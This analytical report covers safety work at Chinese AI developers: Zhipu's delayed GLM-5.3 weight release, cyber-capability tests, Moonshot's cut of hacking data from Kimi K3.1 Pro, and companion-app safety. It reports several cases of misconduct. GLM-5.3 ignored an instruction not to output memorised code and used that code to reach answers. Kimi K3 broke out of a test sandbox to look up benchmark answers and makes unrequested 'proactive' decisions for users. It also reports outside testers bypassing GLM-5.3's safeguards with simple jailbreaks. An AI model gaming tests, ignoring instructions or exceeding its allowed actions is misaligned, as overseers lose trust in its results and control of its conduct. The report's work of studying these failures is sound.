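GLM-5.3's lead over the Anthropic model on CyberGym drew the most attention, but it amounts to only ten or eleven of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. CyberGym scores are also a poor guide to how many new flaws a model would find. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by an Italian technology company, notes that the paper behind the benchmark reported 759 crashes, from which people confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. The exploitation scores matter more for safety. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's result on ExploitBench and more than tripled it on ExploitGym, though it remained well behind the two American models.

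Zhipu said it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Paying customers could still use the model immediately through Zhipu's coding subscriptions and its online service for developers. Zhipu reserved the sensitive exploit functions for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

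Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. The delay was also a change for Zhipu, which had presented GLM-5's CyberGym score as a measure of ability, with no consequence for the release. GLM-5.3's cyber tests count as a dangerous-capability evaluation because Zhipu's concern about hacking changed when and how it released the model. Zhipu did not say what score would have led to a longer delay or a cancelled release.

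### What Zhipu and its partners tested

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that Zhipu worked with two universities, Tsinghua and Nankai, and six security organisations, including the company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Zhipu thus had help from experts it did not have to employ, some of them at the giant Tencent.

The article calls the partners' work "red-teaming", but the results it gives are flaws in other people's software. The partners used the model to search for bugs in products such as Android, Windows and macOS. Zhipu reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects on the day it announced the model, so much of this work must have come before the two-week delay. Reports differ on whether the thousand or so most serious flaws were "critical and high" or "medium-to-high". According to noze, Zhipu's public ledger had disclosed 53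 of the findings by 18 August, and partner organisations had submitted most of the entries. Secrecy is normal before a flaw is repaired, because publishing it would help attackers.

A search of this kind measures what the model can do for a skilled defender and, indirectly, for an attacker. It does not test whether a stranger can persuade the model to carry out an attack. Zhipu may have tested that too, since it said it had added several layers of protection. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

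Zhipu's screening and monitoring run on its own servers, so people who download the weights get only the trained refusals. They can remove these refusals, as they can with Alibaba's open models.

Zhipu published the weights on the evening of 28 August. It had first carried out two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card gives no results from this assessment, such as refusal rates or jailbreak tests, and does not describe what the staff changed. It does explain the settings for the cyber benchmarks, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach. The cyber scores are the same as those from the launch, so Zhipu either did not change the model's hacking ability or did not measure it again.

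The licence adds one precaution, a Zhipu security review that any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass before it sells access to GLM-5.3 as a model service. Zhipu alone decides what the review covers, according to noze's analysis *GLM-5.3*. All four giants and the big American cloud companies exceed the threshold. The review could improve the filters on services with many users. But smaller hosts are exempt, and a criminal who runs the model privately will not apply for a licence. The clause does less for safety than it does to give Zhipu some power over its largest potential competitors in selling GLM-5.3.

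### GLM-5.3-Flash came out without a delay

On 26 August, two days before the assessment of GLM-5.3 ended, Zhipu released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence. The smaller model has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model. The licence lets anyone use and alter the model for almost any purpose and requires no security review.

Flash had already been available for some time under the name Ox Alpha, and users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, had tried it without knowing who made it. This gave Zhipu some experience of how the model behaved with real users, but it did not announce a safety assessment like the one for GLM-5.3.

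There is a reasonable case for treating the two models differently, because smaller models are usually weaker and a company with few safety staff should test its strongest model first. But Anthropic found that Flash could build a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, according to Le Fil IA (2026), a French site that summarises AI news. An attacker could therefore download a capable hacking model while Zhipu was still assessing the bigger one.

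If Zhipu had published a safety framework with a threshold for hacking ability and reported Flash's score against it, outsiders could judge whether the smaller model was safe enough to release immediately. Without that information, they don't know whether Zhipu tested Flash's hacking ability and was satisfied with the result, or didn't test it.

### What outside testers found

Zhipu had some warning about its safeguards before it announced GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2 in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about five months old, and called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers in Russian-language forums were already discussing how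 easily they could get around the model's refusals.

Tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that two more weeks of work did not solve the problem. In simulated tests, Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Zhipu released the model without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers think open ones are dangerous. But the paper also cites CAISI, which does not sell models and found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

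Anthropic's results on ability were less lopsided than Zhipu's own benchmarks. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. These numbers appear in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of the released version of GLM-5.3 by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks. Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route into a simulated network, move between machines and recover when something failed. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. The lack of refusals is weaker evidence than Anthropic's bypass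 rates, because Zhipu wanted the model to help with legitimate security testing and a simulated attack may look like legitimate testing.

Irregular also found an alignment problem in a separate test. It told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Zhipu had tried to prevent this sort of shortcut in training but evidently did not fully succeed.

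Recalling code from training may also have helped the model's cyber scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. It reviewed a set of successful attempts and found that recalled code had contributed to about 80% of them. Zhipu blocked most of the internet and removed version histories during its CyberGym runs, but neither measure stops a model from recalling a program it saw in training. Closed models also recall code, so this affects comparisons with GLM-5.3 less than it affects claims about how well any of these models would attack unfamiliar software.

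Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits Zhipu's published scores. Zhipu seems to have reported the model's capabilities honestly, and the outside tests mainly cast doubt on its safeguards.

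By 6 October, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. But five and a half weeks is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. The hardware needed may also have kept casual users away. Cornelißen (2026) estimates in the headline of *GLM-5.3* that even a compressed copy needs 217 gigabytes of memory. That is far more than an ordinary computer has, but a well-funded group could rent the machines.

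Open weights also help defenders. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails stopped American models from helping.

### What a two-week delay can achieve

The days before the weights come out are a developer's last chance to change the model or cancel the release. Testing then is most useful if a bad result could stop the release. Zhipu announced the length of the delay before the assessment was finished and then kept to it exactly. It never said it would postpone the release again if the testers found something terrible, though it might have done so.

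Zhipu could have used the time to make the model itself less dangerous, by training stronger refusals, as it says it did, or by trying to remove the model's knowledge of how to write exploits. But removing that knowledge would have damaged the ability Zhipu was advertising to defenders. Zhipu acknowledged in its announcement that it would lose control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

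A delay can also let defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it, if defenders get access first. Two weeks is short for this, because researchers commonly give a software maker around 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and users then have to install the fix. Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April and still had not released it generally when GLM-5.3 came out. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

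The delay was also short compared with the gap between open and closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months. Two more weeks would lengthen that gap by roughly a tenth.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. If Zhipu had given an outside body early access and promised to publish that body's findings, buyers and defenders would have known about the weak safeguards before anyone could download the model. CAISI, a US government body, would have been an awkward choice for a company on a US trade blacklist, but Shanghai AI Laboratory or one of the security firms that already had access could have done the testing.

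### A real precaution or a cheap advertisement

One reason to take the delay seriously is that nobody required it. Zhipu could have published the weights on 14 August, as it had done with GLM-5.2 in June. It had good reason to publish as fast as it could, because it was still losing money, its open models attract developers, and its rival Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which was about equally capable. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told reporters that week that Zhipu was on "a completely unsustainable commercial footing".

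Zhipu also admitted that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected and that it could not control the weights after release. Both admissions were embarrassing, and a company that cared only about publicity would have had little reason to make them.

But the delay cost Zhipu very little. It sold online access to GLM-5.3 from the first day, and such access already brought in most of its revenue. During the two-week delay, no other company could host the model without Zhipu's permission. Ten safety staff on average pay cost about half a million yuan a fortnight, and Zhipu would have paid the Safety Center's wages anyway. Computing for the tests would have added to that, but Zhipu was already running large cyber benchmarks for its model card.

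The announcement was also good advertising. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release right away also implies that the model is very good, and Anthropic had shown in April how much attention this can bring. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) led with the claim that Zhipu had beaten Anthropic on a key cybersecurity test. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie called the model "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. On the same day, Zhipu offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

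Zhipu may have delayed the release both out of concern about the model and for marketing reasons. But the precaution seems to have been limited from the start, since Zhipu fixed the length of the delay in advance, kept the results of its assessment out of the model card, and released Flash under a looser licence before the fortnight was over. The delay still counts as frontier-safety work, because Zhipu tested for a severe risk and changed a release as a result, but it was a small amount of such work for a model this capable.

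Zhipu made its next model, GLM-5.4, available to its coding subscribers in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The August delay will look more like the beginning of a policy if the company assesses GLM-5.4 before publishing its weights, reports the findings, and is willing to delay publication over a bad result.

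## Safety work at Moonshot and MiniMax

Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, four days after British and American government testers reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. In October the company removed hacking material from the training data for the next version and measured the effect. MiniMax's clearest safety duties come from its companion apps, where the main dangers are to children and people in emotional distress. Much less public evidence exists about its frontier-safety work. The Future of Life Institute left both companies out of its 2026 index, so the index does not count their safety papers.

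### How well Kimi K3 could hack

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested the model together before that date. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July and covers two tests.

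The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

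In the second test, called "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real networks are often harder targets than the simulated one in the test, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route built for an attacker to find. They could also run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

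K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. For an attacker without special access, the practical gap between the models was therefore smaller than the difference in their scores.

Moonshot already had reason to expect such scrutiny, because NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, had tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, behind GPT-5 at 65.6% but ahead of the three DeepSeek models in the comparison.

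### The weights came out on schedule

Moonshot released the weights as promised, with a 47-page technical report and new commercial restrictions in the licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. There is no sign that the company changed the model's safeguards in the four days after the assessment. It probably could not have improved them much in that time, because training such a large model to refuse dangerous requests reliably takes longer.

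Moonshot could have postponed the release, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3 the following month, but it had a commercial reason to hurry. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, explained in the article that open weights let a company use hardware that others have bought. Cloud providers can host the model, so it spreads much further than its developer's own chips would allow.

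This supports a modified version of the economic explanation. A chip shortage may affect safety more by encouraging a company to publish weights it can never take back than by making tests too expensive. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a warning from Britain's AISI that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot had just raised billions of dollars, so it could have afforded a short delay, which would at least have given it time to respond to the testers' finding.

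### Safety in Moonshot's own documents

Moonshot had published some safety testing a year earlier. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes red-teaming in which the company used Promptfoo, an open-source tool, to generate hostile requests and disguise them in various ways. The requests covered cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, as well as hate speech and privacy. Moonshot compared K2's responses with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

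Like the jailbreak tests in Tencent's scanner, this is mostly product safety, with a small overlap with frontier safety where the requests concern weapons.

K3's launch post reports results on coding, office work, web research and images, but none from safety tests. Moonshot also reports a result on PostTrain Bench, which measures how well an AI agent can train other models, and mentions that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. Like ByteDance and Tencent, Moonshot presented these abilities as a selling point, not a risk.

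According to a footnote in the post, when Moonshot ran its in-house coding benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% of the tasks triggered that model's cyber guard. Programmers who keep triggering a guard during ordinary work may switch to a model without one. Moonshot sells to programmers, so it has a commercial reason to keep its safeguards loose even when it can afford better ones.

The launch post also lists K3's limitations. One is "excessive proactiveness", which means that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it encounters a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot AI attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, and advises anyone who needs the agent to stay within firm limits to write stricter instructions. Moonshot deserves credit for disclosing this alignment problem, but its remedy leaves the work to customers, and an agent inclined to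 improvise may not follow the stricter instructions either.

In August, the American firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test developed by Britain's AISI, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. The model had searched online for the benchmark's answers. This is less alarming than ROME's cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba, and the researchers thought other capable models would probably find the same shortcut. But it is to be expected from a model that Moonshot had already described as too ready to improvise.

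### Outside tests of biological risk

Moonshot's launch post doesn't mention testing whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon, and the outside evidence is weak. In September, *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reported that researchers had got such advice from the model. This suggests that its refusals are unreliable, but it doesn't show that Kimi would give an attacker serious help.

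For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a rival developer tried to measure how much AI models help people plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Ten people used K3, and ten used an early version of the developer's own model, Beam. The study involved no laboratory work. The K3 users scored 6.6 on average and the Beam users 0.4.

The difference comes almost entirely from one K3 user, who scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined total. The other nine averaged about 1.1. The report states that the result was not statistically significant, and the developer had an interest in showing that Beam was the safer model. We can't tell whether K3 helped the high scorer or whether that person would have done well with either model.

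The trial is more informative about cost. It needed 20 participants, two chatbots and people qualified to mark the plans. Moonshot could have paid for a larger version many times over in 2026, and probably in 2025 as well.

### What Moonshot cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and promised to release its weights by 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns how to respond. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that, for this release, the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice environments but kept general programming.

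The company acted because it had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier adds that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That seems too generous, because practising security tasks directly trains some of the relevant skills.

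Moonshot then used an internal test to measure the effect of the cut. It gave the model the source code and compiled program of software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint. To pass, the model had to run code of its own choosing on the target within three attempts, with the software's usual defences on. The scores for K3 and DeepSeek's model come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

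| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyber material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the cyber material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training had added to K3's score. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a much better hacking tool than K3, which had worried the government testers three months earlier.

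The effect was probably so small for two reasons. Moonshot deliberately kept the model's general programming skill, which is useful for writing exploits. The company also started from K3, which had already learned a good deal about security, and leaving material out of later training does not remove what a model has learned. To get a much larger effect, Moonshot would have had to filter the data from the start of training or use a method designed to remove knowledge.

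Even so, this is the best frontier-safety work either company is known to have done. Moonshot tested for a severe risk, changed the model in response and published a comparison with and without the change. The precaution also remains in downloaded copies of the model, unlike the server-side filters that Zhipu put around GLM-5.3. The work required substantial computing power, because Moonshot had to train and test a version of a very large model that it did not intend to release.

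### A standard that moves with the competition

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argued that K3.1 Pro met this standard because the model was weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the cut also lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to below it.

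But closed models come with safeguards, so a slightly weaker open model may still be more useful to a criminal. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, especially organisations with old software that seldom gets a security review.

The standard also sets no upper limit. As the best closed models improve, Moonshot may release steadily more dangerous open ones, always a few months behind. A fixed threshold in a safety framework would apply regardless of what competitors had released. Moonshot has not said how capable a model would have to be for the company to keep its weights private.

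### Why Moonshot changed course in October

Moonshot's stated reason is believable, since the company had watched the model's hacking scores rise during training. It also had political reasons to be careful. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions "will be on the table", as Lawfare reports. The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot was preparing a stock-market listing as well, which gave it another reason to show restraint.

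Chinese policy probably mattered less to the decision. The government proposed limits on exports of some AI hacking tools about a week before Moonshot's announcement. By then the company must have chosen its training data and finished most of the training, though it may have known the proposal was coming.

The alleged distillation could also help explain K3's weak results in July. The Decoder suggested that the gap in hacking ability fits the accusation. A model that learned to program from American models' answers would see few examples of the attacks those models refuse to carry out. If so, K3's relative weakness was an accident of its training, not a precaution. K3.1 Pro's much higher scores suggest that Moonshot could soon build the missing skill without help, which made a deliberate limit more important.

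Moonshot had far more money in October than at the start of the year, so the change fits the idea that companies do more safety work as they get richer. But it already had most of that money when it released K3's weights in July, so a lack of money was probably no longer the main obstacle by then.

### Talkie and the safety of companion apps

MiniMax's best-known companion app is Talkie, where users talk with AI characters they choose or design. Its counterpart in China is Xingye. Many of these conversations are romantic or confessional, and some users return every day. The obvious dangers are that a child gets into a sexual conversation, that a character encourages someone to harm themselves, and that a lonely person comes to depend on the app.

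In April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued a rule on such services that took effect on 15 July. According to Concordia AI, it covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exempts everyday tools such as tutoring bots. The rule bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and requires separate modes for different age groups and parental consent for users under 14. It also bans content that might provoke extreme emotions in minors or lead them to copy dangerous behaviour.

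The rule affects adults too. An earlier draft would have required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. Under the final version, the provider should intervene with suitable help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is cheaper than keeping staff on standby, but the company still has to recognise a crisis among a very large number of ordinary conversations, many of them role-play in which a character may talk about death when the user is in no danger.

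These duties apply most directly to Xingye, since Talkie's users are mainly abroad, but foreign lawmakers have similar concerns. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. MiniMax would therefore need much the same safeguards for both apps, but Talkie's would have to work in more languages and comply with several legal systems.

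A company with apps like these needs people who can estimate users' ages, train classifiers to recognise self-harm and sexual content, and check how characters behave in conversations that last for weeks. Long conversations are especially difficult because a model may gradually follow its character's personality and stop keeping to its earlier limits. All of this is product safety, and a failure can seriously hurt a user and lead to a fine or the app's removal from an app store.

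Emotional dependence is harder to deal with than explicit content because the users most likely to be dependent, those who talk to the same character for hours each day, are also loyal customers. MiniMax can block a forbidden word without losing much revenue, but a reminder to log off works only if people spend less time in the app. More money would not remove this conflict of interest, although a company that depends less on companion apps can more easily accept the lost revenue.

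Researchers could in principle use Talkie to study manipulation, a frontier-safety topic, because a companion app is an unusually realistic place to test how far an AI character can change a user's beliefs or decisions. Such a study would need consent and careful ethical review.

MiniMax also has a strong reason to spend safety effort on copyright filters for its video generator, Hailuo AI, because Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the company in September 2025 over videos of their characters. Such filters don't address the risks of weapons or loss of control.

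### What is known about frontier safety at MiniMax

It is unclear how many people at MiniMax work on safety, or whether any of them test its language models for dangerous capabilities. The company's financial accounts are unlikely to show this, because accounting rules do not require it to report safety research separately from other research, or to distinguish engineers who work on child protection from researchers who study deception. Even a large safety budget could go almost entirely to safety work on its consumer apps, Talkie and Hailuo.

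MiniMax may have had less reason than Moonshot to test its models' hacking ability, since GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking in June, which implies that MiniMax's models were weaker. But a model that is mediocre at hacking may still be good at biology.

MiniMax's shift towards business customers also makes this testing more relevant, because those customers want agents that write code and operate software. The risks of such agents are closer to those of Kimi and GLM than to those of Talkie. If MiniMax assigns its safety staff according to the products it used to depend on, they will be working on the wrong risks.

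### Two startups with different customers

| | Moonshot | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Private investors and sales of AI | Investors, the stock market and sales of AI |
| Main users | Programmers and office workers | Companion and video app users, and increasingly businesses |
| Main pressure for safety work | Foreign governments and worries about hacking | Rules on minors and users in crisis |
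| Known frontier-safety work | Cyber data cut from K3.1 Pro, with a published test of the effect | None clearly established |

Both companies depend on investors who expect fast growth, and both had enough money for a small safety team before 2026. Moonshot has clearly done more visible frontier-safety work, though most of the difference comes from a single release in October. In July, judging by K3's launch, the two would have looked much more alike.

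Their customers explain part of the difference. A company with a popular companion app has to protect children whether or not it cares about severe AI risks, and this occupies staff who might otherwise work on those risks. But it isn't clear that Moonshot's customers wanted it to cut Kimi's hacking skills. Programmers use the same skills to check their code, and security teams would probably have preferred the stronger version.

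The models' ability explains the difference at least as well as money does. Two governments tested K3 because it was among the strongest open-weight models, and Moonshot made its cut after seeing K3.1 Pro's hacking scores rise. If MiniMax's open models reach a similar level and the company neither tests them for hacking nor limits what it releases, ability will no longer fully explain the difference.

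## The companies compared on papers, staff, pledges and test results

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index graded the safety practices of only two of the seven companies, Alibaba and Zhipu, which scored 0.87 and 0.88 out of 4.3. For the other five, we have to compare job advertisements, pledges and test results, none of which covers every company.

### How the institute graded the companies

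In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute chose nine developers for the index. It considered which companies had the best models on Arena, a public leaderboard, and whether they were still investing in new models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek stayed in for one more edition although it no longer had a model in the top ten. A company's absence from the index is therefore not a judgment on its safety.

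The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and the survey that Zhipu answered and Alibaba did not. On 3 June they gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to published research and another to internal monitoring. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count as much together as the ten on information sharing.

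| Domain | Indicators | Zhipu | Alibaba | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | F | F | D− | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | C− | C− | F | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | D− | D− | D | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | F | D− | F | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | D | D | D | B+ |
| Overall score | 37 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 2.66 |

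The institute also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so they would not judge Chinese companies purely by the Western habit of publishing voluntary policies. It says the grades of Zhipu and Alibaba largely reflect this regulation, not their own leadership. Since both companies are subject to the same national rules, credit for those rules probably raised both scores and doesn't show which company does more by choice.

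The institute is not neutral about AI. It has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and it chose the indicators and the panel. But such a bias would lower every company's grades, and it is hard to see why it would favour Zhipu over Alibaba or the reverse.

### A tie between a giant and a startup

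The 0.01 difference between Zhipu and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had raised Alibaba's grade by a single step, or about 0.3 points, Alibaba's score would have risen by 0.06 in that domain and by 0.01 overall, which would have tied it with Zhipu. The survey answers mistakenly included on Alibaba's evidence sheet could easily have had a larger effect.

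Alibaba and Zhipu got the same grade in five of the six domains. In governance, Alibaba got a D− and Zhipu an F, for reasons that have little to do with frontier safety. Some reviewers found hardly anything to evaluate at Zhipu, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. Alibaba got the higher grade even though reviewers found a documented case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

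The overall score is a poor measure of frontier-safety work because it also counts current harms. xAI ranks below both Alibaba and Zhipu, even though it has published a safety framework and reported more tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks than either. It lost ground on current harms, partly because of a terrible product-safety failure in which people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

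Zhipu and Alibaba have the same grades in risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, the three domains closest to frontier safety. If wealth made a large difference to this kind of work, we would expect Alibaba, whose research budget was about 25 times Zhipu's, to have a better grade in at least one of them. But a low grade can hide differences, since an F covers everything from no work at all to a private programme that a company never mentions.

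Zhipu listed on the stock market between the index's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Its overall grade fell from D to D−, while Alibaba's stayed at D−. The new money evidently did not produce a quick improvement visible to outsiders, but five months is a short time to build a safety programme. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer, so the one-step drop may not reflect any change at Zhipu.

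Most of the visible frontier-safety work at the seven companies came after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the next edition should be more informative, especially if it includes more of the seven.

### Extreme-risk papers

The institute counted the papers relevant to extreme risks that each company published from 2023 to the end of May 2026. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. Zhipu, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral had none.

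Four papers are too few to show much about whether money matters in China, although Alibaba's four to Zhipu's none looks like the best evidence for it in the index. If the two companies were equally likely to write each such paper, all four would come from Alibaba about 6% of the time. If Alibaba had three times as many AI researchers, and a researcher at either company were equally likely to write one, the chance would rise to about 32%. The real ratio of researchers could be higher still, so Alibaba's lead may show only that it is bigger.

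Paper counts at Western companies don't follow wealth closely either. Anthropic depends on investors and AI revenue, as the Chinese startups do, yet it has published five times as many of these papers as Meta, which is highly profitable. Anthropic has raised far more than Zhipu, so a company may still need some minimum level of funding to do any of this research. Above any such minimum, a company's interest in the subject seems to matter a great deal.

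The list may also miss security research and papers in Chinese. For example, a study of how attackers take over an AI agent might appear at a security conference under a title that doesn't suggest extreme risks.

Joint papers are harder to count. Tencent employees wrote *The Missing Half* with researchers at Tsinghua University, so it could count as one Tencent paper, a fraction of one or none. This choice can change the result for a company with two or three papers, but it hardly matters for one with dozens.

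Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety across China in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That one-month total is 14 times the number the Future of Life Institute counted for Alibaba in more than three years, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the two organisations probably use different criteria.

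These are national totals, so they can't be used to rank the seven companies. They do show that frontier-safety research is more common in China than the companies' own output would suggest. According to EconoTimes, most of the research groups are at universities, which have much less money and computing power than Alibaba or Tencent, so some safety research evidently doesn't require a large company's resources.

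### Safety staff and job advertisements

Zhipu is the only one of the seven companies to have given a number for its safety staff, and its "10+" people make up about 1% of its workforce. ByteDance has not said how many people work in its new department, though AsiaOne reported that it was recruiting ten researchers. The size of the teams at Alibaba and Tencent is unknown, and even less is known about safety staff at Baidu, Moonshot and MiniMax.

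Job advertisements are an indirect way to compare what the companies want their staff to do. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, covers advertisements from ByteDance, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek, but leaves out Tencent and Baidu. It records whether each company was hiring in each of eight areas.

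| Area | Alibaba | ByteDance | Zhipu | MiniMax | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Role-play and companions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Image and video generation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI for science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robotics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wearables and other hardware | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
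| Cars | Yes | No | No | No | No |

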